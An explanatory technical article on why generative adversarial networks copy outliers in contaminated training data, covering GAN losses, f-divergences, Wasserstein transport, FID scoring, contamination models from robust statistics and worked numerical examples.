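# Why generative adversarial networks reproduce outliers in contaminated training data, and the training objectives designed to ignore them

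## GANs and the distances they minimise

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce new samples, most often images, that resemble those in a training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples. The other, the discriminator, scores samples to distinguish real ones from generated ones, and its scores are used to train the generator.

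Training sets often contain outliers, samples that do not belong there. For example, the sketch portion of DomainNet, a public image collection, includes many pictures that are not sketches. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi trained an ordinary GAN on it for *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020), and the network generated some non-sketches too. Most proposed remedies keep the GAN's two networks but change the measure of difference that training minimises, so this section first describes the standard measures.

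The clean distribution is the one the user wants the generator to learn. The observed distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, is the one the training samples come from, outliers included. The generator's output has distribution $p_G$.

### The original game

The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers from some simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and returns a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample came from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

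$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is large when $D$ scores real samples near 1, and the second is large when $D$ scores generated samples near 0. Training updates $D$ to increase the sum and $G$ to decrease it. $G$ affects only the second term.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm takes a batch of training samples and a batch of generated ones, updates the discriminator's parameters with one gradient step that increases the objective, and repeats this $k$ times. Then it draws new noise and updates the generator with one step that decreases the objective. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, which requires the least computation. The generator never receives a training image. All its information about the data comes through the discriminator's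 gradient, which is why so many of the robust methods intervene there.

With the loss as written, the generator learns slowly early in training, when its samples are poor and the discriminator gives them scores near 0. If $D(G(z))=0.01$, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before squashing to the range 0 to 1) has size 0.01, so the generator barely changes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point and leaves the game's fixed point unchanged.

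What does the game minimise? Hold $G$ fixed and let $D$ be the best function possible. At each point $x$ the objective contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))$, which peaks at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

The best score $D^*$ is 2/3 where real samples are twice as dense as generated ones, and 1/2 where the densities match. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}},p_G)$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the observed distribution, including its outliers.

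This derivation lets both players choose any function. In practice, the players are networks with finitely many parameters, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs states that the convergence results, which depend on convexity, do not carry over to them. The divergence is best read as a target that training is not guaranteed to reach.

### Divergences built from density ratios

Jensen-Shannon belongs to a large family, the f-divergences. For two distributions with densities $\mu$ and $\nu$, an f-divergence is

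$$D_f(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\int \nu(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}\right)dx,$$

where $f$ is a convex function (with a mild continuity condition) and $f(1)=0$, so that identical distributions score zero. The choice of $f$ fixes how heavily each departure of the ratio from 1 counts.

Suppose the training data $\nu$ take the values 0, 1 and 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the generator $\mu$ produces 0 and 1 with probability 0.5 each. The ratios of $\mu$ to $\nu$ at the three values are then 1, 1.25 and 0. The integral becomes a sum of three terms, which for $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ is $0.5\cdot 0+0.4\cdot 0.125+0.1\cdot 0.5=0.1$. The rest of this table gives the same sum for other choices of $f$, using natural logarithms throughout.

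| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.10 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $t\log t$ | 0.11 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.125 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[t\log t-(t+1)\log\tfrac{t+1}{2}\right]$ | 0.037 |

Total variation (TV) also has a plainer definition: the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event,

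$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_A|\mu(A)-\nu(A)|.$$

Here the event "the value is 10" attains it, with probability 0.1 under the data and 0 under the generator. TV never exceeds 1.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\int\mu\log(\mu/\nu)$, depends on the order of its arguments. The table has the generator first. With the data first, the answer is infinite, because the data contain a value to which the generator gives no probability. Jensen-Shannon avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m=\tfrac12(\mu+\nu)$:

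$$\mathrm{JS}(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|m).$$

It is symmetric and cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, the value for two distributions with no overlap.

Any member of the family can drive a GAN. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka showed this in *f-GAN* (2016), using the convex conjugate of $f$, defined as $f^*(t)=\sup_u\{ut-f(u)\}$. Their discriminator $T$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[T(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}[f^*(T(x))].$$

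For any $T$, this quantity is a lower bound on $D_f(p_{\text{data}}\|p_G)$, and under mild conditions the bound is exact at $T(x)=f'(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_G(x))$. A discriminator network of limited capacity may not reach this $T$, in which case the generator trains against an underestimate of the divergence. The original GAN is the special case in which $f$ yields the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a factor of two and a constant. Changing $f$ gives a new training loss, which makes the construction convenient for designing GANs that react less to outliers.

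### Transport plans and the marginal constraint

An f-divergence depends only on ratios, not on where the points lie. If the value 10 in the example were changed to 1,000, every entry in the table would stay the same. Optimal transport measures difference by distance instead. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, it measures how far, on average, the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other.

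Take three data points at 1, 2 and 9 and three generated points at 1, 3 and 4, each carrying a third of its distribution's mass. A transport plan is a table of how much mass goes from each data point to each generated point. This is the cheapest one:

| | to 1 | to 3 | to 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| from 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| from 9 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
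| Column total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The three shipments travel distances 0, 1 and 5, so the average distance is $(0+1+5)/3=2$. Sending 2 to 4 and 9 to 3 is also a valid plan, with an average distance of $8/3$.

In a legal plan, each row adds up to the mass of its data point, and each column to the mass of its generated point. This is the marginal constraint. For a general plan $\pi(x,y)$ it reads $\int\pi(x,y)\,dy=\mu(x)$ and $\int\pi(x,y)\,dx=\nu(y)$. Every unit of mass in both distributions must therefore be moved, possibly a distance of zero. This includes the third of the data mass at 9, which is far from everything the generator produces and accounts for five-sixths of the total cost.

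The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest legal plan,

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|x-y\|,$$

where $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of plans that satisfy the marginal constraint. In the earlier example with values 0, 1 and 10, the cheapest plan moves a tenth of the mass from 10 to 1, so $W=0.9$. With the value 10 replaced by 1,000 it would be 99.9.

Searching over plans is hopeless for images, since the table would need an entry for every pair. There is a second route to the same number, known as the dual form. Call a function $\varphi$ 1-Lipschitz if $|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)|\le\|x-y\|$ for every pair of points, meaning that its slope never exceeds 1 in any direction. For any such function, $\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)$ is at most the distance from $x$ to $y$. Average that inequality over a transport plan. The right side becomes the plan's cost. On the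 left, the marginal constraint guarantees that the $x$'s are distributed as $\mu$ and the $y$'s as $\nu$, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[\varphi]$. So every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on the transport cost, and a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein states that the best such function closes the gap:

$$W(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\varphi\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\varphi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[\varphi(y)].$$

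For the six points above, $\varphi(x)=|x-3|$ is such a function. Its average is $(2+1+6)/3=3$ over the data and $(2+0+1)/3=1$ over the generated points. The difference is 2, which equals the minimum transport cost. Transport theorists call $\varphi$ a potential, and in a GAN the discriminator serves as the potential.

### The Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou built a GAN on the dual form in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). Their motivation had nothing to do with outliers. They wanted a loss whose gradient remains useful when real and generated samples hardly overlap, and they made the case with two parallel lines. Let the data lie on a vertical segment and the generator produce the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. For every $\theta\neq0$ the TV is 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log2$ and the KL divergence is infinite, so none of them registers that a small shift is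 better than a large one. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the generator closes in. (Their printed formula for Jensen-Shannon lacks the two halves, though the value $\log 2$ needs them.)

The Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, puts the observed distribution and the generator's distribution into the dual form:

$$\min_G\;\max_{D\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

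The discriminator, now called a critic, outputs a score that can be any real number instead of a probability. Only the limit on the critic's slope stops the difference from growing without bound.

A neural network does not automatically satisfy this limit on its slope, so Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping, which resets any weight outside $[-0.01,0.01]$ to the nearest end of that range after every update. Clipping bounds the slope by an unknown $K$ that depends on the architecture, so the game yields the Wasserstein distance only up to scale. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". With a wide range, training the critic to its optimum can take very long, and with a narrow one the gradients can vanish.

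Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues confirmed in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that clipping also drives critics towards overly simple functions, and replaced it with a gradient penalty. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere, so they added the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big],\qquad\lambda=10,$$

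to the critic's loss. The points $\hat x$ lie at random positions on straight lines between real and generated samples. The optimal critic has gradient length 1 along the lines that join points matched by the best transport plan, which is the reason for checking there and for penalising slopes below 1 as well as above. Gulrajani and colleagues then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet photographs. By one threshold of image quality, 147 of them succeeded only with the penalised WGAN and none succeeded only with the original GAN loss; 42 worked with both. The result made this version, WGAN-GP, a common baseline in contamination experiments. It remains a soft constraint, enforced at sampled points, so a trained critic approximates the Wasserstein distance rather than computing it.

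### Scoring generators against clean images

The training loss is a poor yardstick for comparing methods that each change the loss. Most studies of image generators report the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead, where lower is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues proposed it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). They pass real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and record the activations of its last pooling layer. From these they compute a mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones. Then they treat both sets as Gaussian and calculate

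$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

This is the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, in the version that averages squared distances. For a single feature, it equals the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

A generator's FID depends on which real images serve as the reference. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 1 over the clean images and equals 10 on every outlier. A generator whose output is one-tenth outliers has mean 1 and variance 9.9, and its FID against the clean images is about 5.6. Its FID against a training set with the same contamination is 0. A generator that had learned only the clean images would score about 5.6 against that training set, so using it as the reference ranks the two generators in the wrong order.

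Researchers therefore usually contaminate a dataset themselves and keep the original for scoring. Balaji and colleagues mixed handwritten digits or random noise into CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and computed FID against the original photographs. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) also uses uncontaminated CIFAR-10 as its reference. When Heusel and colleagues replaced 25, 50 and then 75 per cent of a set of celebrity faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures, FID rose at each step. But blur and pixel noise also raised FID, so a better FID alone doesn't show whether a robust GAN generated fewer outliers or just sharper pictures. FID also misses differences that its one classifier doesn't detect, which is why *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) adds a score that covers six feature spaces.

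*Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports that the dominant image generators are now diffusion and flow-matching models, which build an image from noise over many small steps. Adversarial losses typically help compress these models into faster ones, as Li, You and Huang describe in *ROAD* (2026). GANs trained from scratch are still competitive where speed matters. In *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), Hyun, Lee and Heo reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet in a single step, compared with 1.13 for the best many-step diffusion model in their comparison.

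## Mathematical models of contaminated training data

Whether an objective can ignore outliers depends on how many there are and what they look like. Researchers state their assumptions about both in a contamination model, which specifies how far the observed distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ may depart from the clean distribution $P$. Most of these models come from robust statistics, where the goal is usually to estimate something much simpler than a distribution of images, such as a mean.

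### Huber's mixture

The standard model bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber:

$$p_{\text{data}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

Each training sample comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from the contaminating distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$, the contamination fraction. $Q$ can be any distribution, such as noise, a single picture repeated thousands of times, or a distribution that overlaps with $P$. The number of outliers is random. With 50,000 samples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it averages 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 49.

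*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains the model's one restriction, which is that contamination can add to the clean distribution but not subtract from it. Suppose $P$ gives each of the ten handwritten digits a probability of 10 per cent. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, every digit still makes up at least 9 per cent of the observed distribution, whatever $Q$ is.

### Rewriting part of the sample

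A more permissive model bounds the total variation between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{data}},P)\le\varepsilon.$$

Every Huber mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$, because its distance from $P$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)$. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) points out that the converse fails, since the total variation model also allows clean data to be removed. For example, if noise replaces every 7 in a dataset of ten equally common digits, the total variation distance is 0.1. A generator that learned to ignore the noise perfectly would still never produce a 7.

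In both models the contamination is settled before anyone draws a sample. Strong contamination drops that limit. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, an adversary inspects $n$ clean samples and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points, where $\varepsilon<1/2$. Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each clean sample, and $\tilde P_n$ the same for the altered set. Each replacement moves at most $1/n$ of the mass, so

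$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_n,\tilde P_n)\le\varepsilon.$$

The bound now applies to the samples themselves. With 50,000 images and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the adversary can rewrite 2,500 of them and no more, but can choose which, and might remove every example of some rare kind. Few image collections have such an enemy. Theorists use the model because a guarantee against it also covers accidents, such as a web scraper that saves the wrong files. (For a Huber mixture the guarantee needs a slightly larger $\varepsilon$, since the number of outliers can exceed its average.)

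An adversary can do more damage if it sees the data before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give the example of estimating how many of $m$ possible values a uniform distribution takes when the adversary can delete samples. If the adversary must commit to the deletions in advance, roughly $\sqrt m$ samples are enough, because the number of values can be estimated from how often they repeat. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and then the task needs roughly $m$ samples.

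Their main theorem limits this advantage. An algorithm that works on $n$ samples against the committed adversary also works against the one who looks at the data, if it runs on $n$ samples picked at random from a larger corrupted set. In their bound, the size of this larger set grows as $n^4$. For 50,000 images that is about $6\times10^{18}$, so the equivalence is useful in theory but not for training an image generator.

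### Outliers defined by distance

The models so far limit the amount of contamination without saying where it lies. Balaji and colleagues start from Huber's mixture and add a condition on location. It involves a comparison distribution, which in a GAN is the generator's output $p_G$. $Q$ counts as an outlier distribution only if

$$W(P,p_G)\ll W(Q,p_G).$$

This condition does not depend on the fraction $\varepsilon$, and "much less than" has no fixed threshold. For their robustness theorem, Balaji and colleagues measure the separation by a number $k\ge1$, defined by $W(Q,P)=k\,W(P,p_G)$.

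Whether $Q$ counts as outlying can change during training, because it depends on $p_G$. If all the clean data lie at 0 on a line and all the outliers at 10, a generator at 1 is 1 away from the clean data and 9 away from the outliers, and $k=10$. With the generator at 0.1, $k=100$. But if training starts with the generator at 9, the distances are 9 and 1, and the clean data look like outliers even though $k=10/9$ still satisfies the theorem's condition $k\ge1$. A method that relies on distance therefore needs the generator to get closer to the clean data than to the outliers at some point, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

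The conclusion also depends on how one measures distance between images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In Euclidean distance, an image of uniform random noise is about 16 units from a plain mid-grey image, while an all-black image is about 28 units from it, although a person would see the black image as closer to the grey one.

*Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses a more detailed distance model, a restricted form of total-variation contamination. It sets a radius $r$ such that deleting any fraction $\varepsilon$ of $P$ moves $P$ by at most $r$ in Wasserstein distance. Contaminated samples within $r$ of the region that $P$ occupies are near outliers. These can stay in the training set because the model requires that each can be paired with a clean location at most $r$ away, without placing more mass anywhere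 than $P$ has there. Contaminated samples beyond $r$ are far outliers, and the model requires them to be far enough away that the paper's filtering method is certain to discard them.

That last requirement can be severe. In their worked example, adapted here to two dimensions, the clean data fill a unit square. One strip of width 0.05 moves from the left edge to just beyond the right edge, and the strip next to it collapses onto a single distant point, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. Under their formula, the distant point must then be more than about 30 side lengths away. With a finite sample, the distance their proof requires grows in proportion to the sample size.

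The proof works at these distances, but the method can succeed at much shorter ones. Xu and colleagues tested six outlier detectors on 500 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The outliers formed a tight cluster, centred either far from the crescents or close to them. The score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier as more suspicious than a random clean point, so random guessing scores 0.5.

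| Detector, with 5 per cent outliers | Near cluster | Far cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SinkWF, one of their own methods | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| SinkMarg, a simpler one that tests points singly | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| An existing spectral filter | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| COPOD, an existing detector based on tail probabilities | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The other two detectors also did better on the far cluster. Even a few units of separation made the outliers much easier to find, at least in two dimensions.

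### Small shifts in every sample

Under Wasserstein contamination, no sample need be an outlier at all. The model bounds the transport distance between the clean and observed distributions,

$$W(P,p_{\text{data}})\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a distance rather than a fraction. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes the result as "small but systematic perturbations of the entire original sample". Faint noise is an example. Adding a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each of the 3,072 numbers in an image moves it by about 1.6 units, so a dataset in which every image has such noise fits the model with $\delta=1.6$. Because $\delta$ limits only the average movement, it could also go on a few samples: a budget of 0.5 lets every sample move by 0.5, or 5 per cent of them move by 10.

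Neither this model nor Huber's contains the other. Shifting every sample slightly can produce a total variation distance of 1, as with the two parallel lines in the Wasserstein GAN argument. Conversely, a Huber mixture with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can have outliers at any distance, and *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* notes that the transport distance grows without limit as the outliers move away.

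An ordinary WGAN already has some protection against small shifts. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, build their estimators on the triangle inequality,

$$W(P,p_G)\le W(p_{\text{data}},p_G)+\delta.$$

A generator that fits the shifted data exactly is at most $\delta$ from the clean distribution. When the contamination consists of distant outliers, $\delta$ is large, so this bound is too loose to be useful.

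A scraped collection may well have both problems, with slight compression damage everywhere and a few files that don't belong. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) combines the two models to cover this case, so an adversary may change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples arbitrarily and also shift all the data by a small average distance.

### Label noise and measurement noise

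Label noise is a different problem, in which the image is legitimate but its class label is wrong. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour, 2026) shows that in flow models the update then goes to the wrong class. Measurement noise is also a separate problem. *AmbientGAN* (Bora, Price and Dimakis) trains on data in which every sample has passed through a lossy measurement, to recover the undamaged distribution rather than reject samples.

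### Classifying actual training sets

The table applies the models to five training sets. The faint-noise set is a constructed example, and the distance judgements are informal.

| Training set | Huber's mixture? | Outliers far away? | Small shift of every sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits mixed in | Yes, $\varepsilon$ known | Yes, once the generator makes photographs | No |
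| CIFAR-10 with some images of pure noise | Yes, $\varepsilon$ known | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| CIFAR-10 with faint noise on every image | No | No outliers | Yes |
| Sketches with photographs or other non-sketches among them | Roughly, $\varepsilon$ unknown | Probably | No |
| MNIST digits with other handwritten characters | Yes, $\varepsilon$ known | Doubtful | No |

The first two are artificial tests by Balaji and colleagues. They kept the total at 50,000 images, so $\varepsilon=0.05$ means 2,500 outliers and 47,500 photographs. Strictly, the fixed count makes this strong contamination, but a mild case, because the adversary chooses the outliers without looking at the data. The tests are also easy because digits and static look nothing like photographs.

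The sketch portion of DomainNet is a more realistic example and harder to classify. Nobody added the non-sketches on purpose, so there is no clean copy from which to compute $\varepsilon$ or either of the distances in the definition. The line between $P$ and $Q$ is also not always obvious. A shaded pencil portrait could be closer in pixel values to a black-and-white photograph than to a line drawing, and the user has to decide whether it belongs.

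In the last row, the outliers share the format of the clean data. Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, contaminate MNIST with cursive Japanese characters from K-MNIST or with characters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets. All three datasets contain small greyscale images of pen strokes. An outlier here may be no farther from a typical 3 than a typical 8 is, so distance is of little help in identifying it.

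### What each objective relies on

Some robust objectives ignore outliers only when they are far from the clean data. Unbalanced transport, which penalizes unmatched mass, leaves a sample out only when moving it would add more to the objective than the penalty. Balaji and colleagues similarly learn low weights for samples that are hard for the generator to produce.

Other methods assume that outliers are few. The clearest example is a GAN that minimises total variation, since contaminating a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data changes its objective by at most $\varepsilon$, wherever the outliers lie. The resulting accuracy is a separate question. Median-based methods can make a stricter assumption. According to *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, one transport method that uses medians of group averages addresses the case in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero as the dataset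 grows.

Partial transport may leave a fixed fraction of mass unmatched, so it too needs a limit on the number of outliers. Even a correct $\varepsilon$ sets only how much mass to discard, and in practice the method chooses which points to discard by distance. In the earlier example, the data points are 1, 2 and 9 and the generated points are 1, 3 and 4. If transport may leave a third of each distribution unmatched, the optimal plan drops the 9, even if the 9 is clean and the 2 is the outlier.

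Labelled examples can replace both assumptions. Gligić and Farahi use a clean reference sample, a rough score for every item in the contaminated pool, and exact labels for a small part of that pool. Their theory places almost no restriction on $Q$ and allows any $\varepsilon$ below 1, so outliers can be the majority, provided that enough clean items remain. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025) starts from two small sets, one known to be clean and one known to be corrupted, and does not require knowing what process caused the corruption.

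Gligić and Farahi's method requires labelled data in which the labels are free of error and the labelled items are drawn at random from the pool. A folder of the most obvious outliers, which is what a user would most easily collect, is not a random sample.

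## Why standard objectives reproduce outliers

Both standard GAN losses are smallest when the generator's distribution equals the observed one, contamination included. A one-dimensional example is enough to show this. Let the clean distribution $P$ be $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let every outlier sit at the point 100. With a contamination fraction of 5 per cent, the observed distribution is

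$$p_{\text{data}}=0.95\,N(0,1)+0.05\,\delta_{100},$$

where $\delta_{100}$ stands for a source that always returns 100. The user wants a generator that produces $N(0,1)$ and nothing else.

### The original GAN loss

With Huber's mixture in place of $p_{\text{data}}$, the best discriminator against a fixed generator becomes

$$D^*(x)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)P(x)+\varepsilon Q(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)P(x)+\varepsilon Q(x)+p_G(x)}.$$

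The formula for $D^*$ depends on $P$ and $Q$ only through their sum, because clean samples and outliers carry the same label, "real". It also uses only the densities at $x$, which is why *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes $D^*$ as a local object.

Suppose the generator has learned $P$ perfectly. The best score around 0 is then $0.95/1.95\approx0.487$, close to the 1/2 it would be if the generator matched the data there. The best score at 100 is 1, since the generator never produces that value.

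With the best discriminator in place, the GAN loss is $-\log4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or

$$-\log4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_G\|m),$$

where $m$ is again the midpoint of the two distributions. Neither KL term can be negative, and both vanish only if $p_{\text{data}}=m=p_G$. This is the optimality proof of Goodfellow and colleagues, and under contamination it becomes a proof that the ideal generator copies the outliers. Any generator that leaves out $Q$ has a higher loss.

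For the generator that fits only $P$, the two KL terms are 0.0100 and 0.0253. Their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.0176 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the GAN loss is 0.035 above its minimum. Moving the outliers elsewhere would not change the divergence, as with every f-divergence.

GANs reproduce outliers even when their loss contains no logarithms. In *Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks*, Tian, Su and Yu (2023) conclude that the least-squares GAN (LSGAN), whose discriminator minimises squared error against a target of 1 for real samples and 0 for generated ones, also converges to the mixture of clean data and outliers. They add that variational autoencoders, another family of generative model, do the same.

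But a minimum at the observed distribution doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. In the example, $D^*$ is 0.487 everywhere the generator produces samples, then jumps to 1 at a single point. Because $D^*$ is flat around the samples near 0, its gradient there is zero and can't move them towards the outliers. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which real and generated samples do not overlap and the best discriminator is constant on each. A trained discriminator is smoother than $D^*$, and whether its score rises towards the outliers depends on its architecture and training.

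### The Wasserstein loss

The Wasserstein GAN copies outliers because of the marginal constraint, which requires a transport plan to give every sample its full weight. The data point at 100 holds 0.05 of the mass, so its row in any valid plan must sum to 0.05. If the generator produces only $N(0,1)$, that mass has to travel about 100 units, which adds $0.05\times100=5$ to the Wasserstein distance. The clean 95 per cent can stay where it is, so the outliers account for the entire distance of 5. Balaji and colleagues identify this constraint as the source of optimal transport's sensitivity to outliers.

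The Wasserstein loss is zero only when no mass has to move, which means the two distributions are identical. It therefore has the same unique minimum as the original GAN loss, which the generator can reach only if five per cent of its samples have the value 100.

Unlike $D^*$, the Wasserstein critic gives the generator a direction. The function $\varphi(x)=x$ has slope 1 everywhere, which is the maximum allowed, and it averages 5 over the data and 0 over the generator's output. The difference equals the transport cost, so $\varphi$ is an optimal critic. Its gradient moves every generated sample towards 100. The gradient that helps the generator reach distant clean data therefore also moves it towards distant outliers.

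The table shows both measures for a generator that produces 100 with probability $w$ and draws from $N(0,1)$ otherwise.

| Share of output at 100 ($w$) | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0176 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 4 |
| 2.5% | 0.0022 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0046 | 5 |

The first percentage point of outliers that the generator produces removes more than half of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Wasserstein distance falls linearly, by one unit per percentage point, and would fall ten times as fast if the outliers were at 1,000. Both measures rise again once the generator produces too many outliers. The copying also occurs beyond toy examples. When Balaji and colleagues trained a WGAN on photographs mixed with handwritten digits, it generated both.

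### When the generator cannot copy

All this assumes a generator flexible enough to produce a bell curve and a separate spike. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* treats the WGAN as a case of minimum distance estimation, which means choosing the distribution in a given family that is closest to the data. If the family contains the observed mixture, that mixture is the closest member, and the generator copies the outliers exactly. If it doesn't, the outliers can still distort the fit by moving or stretching the distribution that should have described the clean data.

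Take the family $N(\theta,1)$, bell curves of fixed width whose centre $\theta$ is the only thing to choose. The right answer is 0. Maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed data most probable on average. For this family it minimises the average of $(x-\theta)^2$, and the solution is the mean of the data:

$$\theta=0.95\cdot0+0.05\cdot100=5.$$

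The fitted curve's centre is five standard deviations from the centre of the clean data and 95 from the outliers, so the curve describes neither. If the width is also fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard deviation is about 21.8 instead of 1.

Minimising the Wasserstein distance gives a very different result. In one dimension this distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which record the share of each distribution below every value. Suppose $\theta$ is slightly above 0, and let $c$ be the point where the two functions cross. The optimal critic slopes down to the left of $c$ and up to the right of it. Its gradient moves generated samples below $c$ to the left and those above $c$ to the right, and since the whole curve has to move as one, these forces cancel when half of the samples are on each side. The crossing point is then the median of the generator's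 distribution, and because the functions are equal there, it is the median of the data too:

$$0.95\,\Phi(\theta)=\tfrac12,\qquad \theta\approx0.07,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$.

The outliers greatly increase the Wasserstein distance but barely change the $\theta$ that minimises it. The distance is 5.00 at $\theta=0$, 4.96 at the optimum, and about 9.3 at $\theta=5$. Almost all of the 4.96 is unavoidable for any $\theta$ near the clean data.

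| Criterion for choosing $\theta$ | Outliers at 100 | Outliers at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5 | 50 |
| Wasserstein with squared distances | 5 | 50 |
| Wasserstein | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 0 |

The result in the second row depends heavily on the cost function. With squared distances, the transport cost is the squared difference of the means plus a term that does not involve $\theta$, so the best $\theta$ is again the mean of the data. Under Jensen-Shannon, the spike adds the same amount for every $\theta$, and the rest is smallest when the two bell curves coincide. An ordinary GAN restricted to this family would therefore ideally ignore the outliers completely, although a flexible one copies them.

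The Wasserstein estimate also gets worse as outliers become more common. $\theta$ is 0.32 with 20 per cent contamination and 0.97 with 40 per cent, and at 50 per cent the median can be arbitrarily far from the clean data. The median argument works only in one dimension, and estimation in high dimensions needs its own theory.

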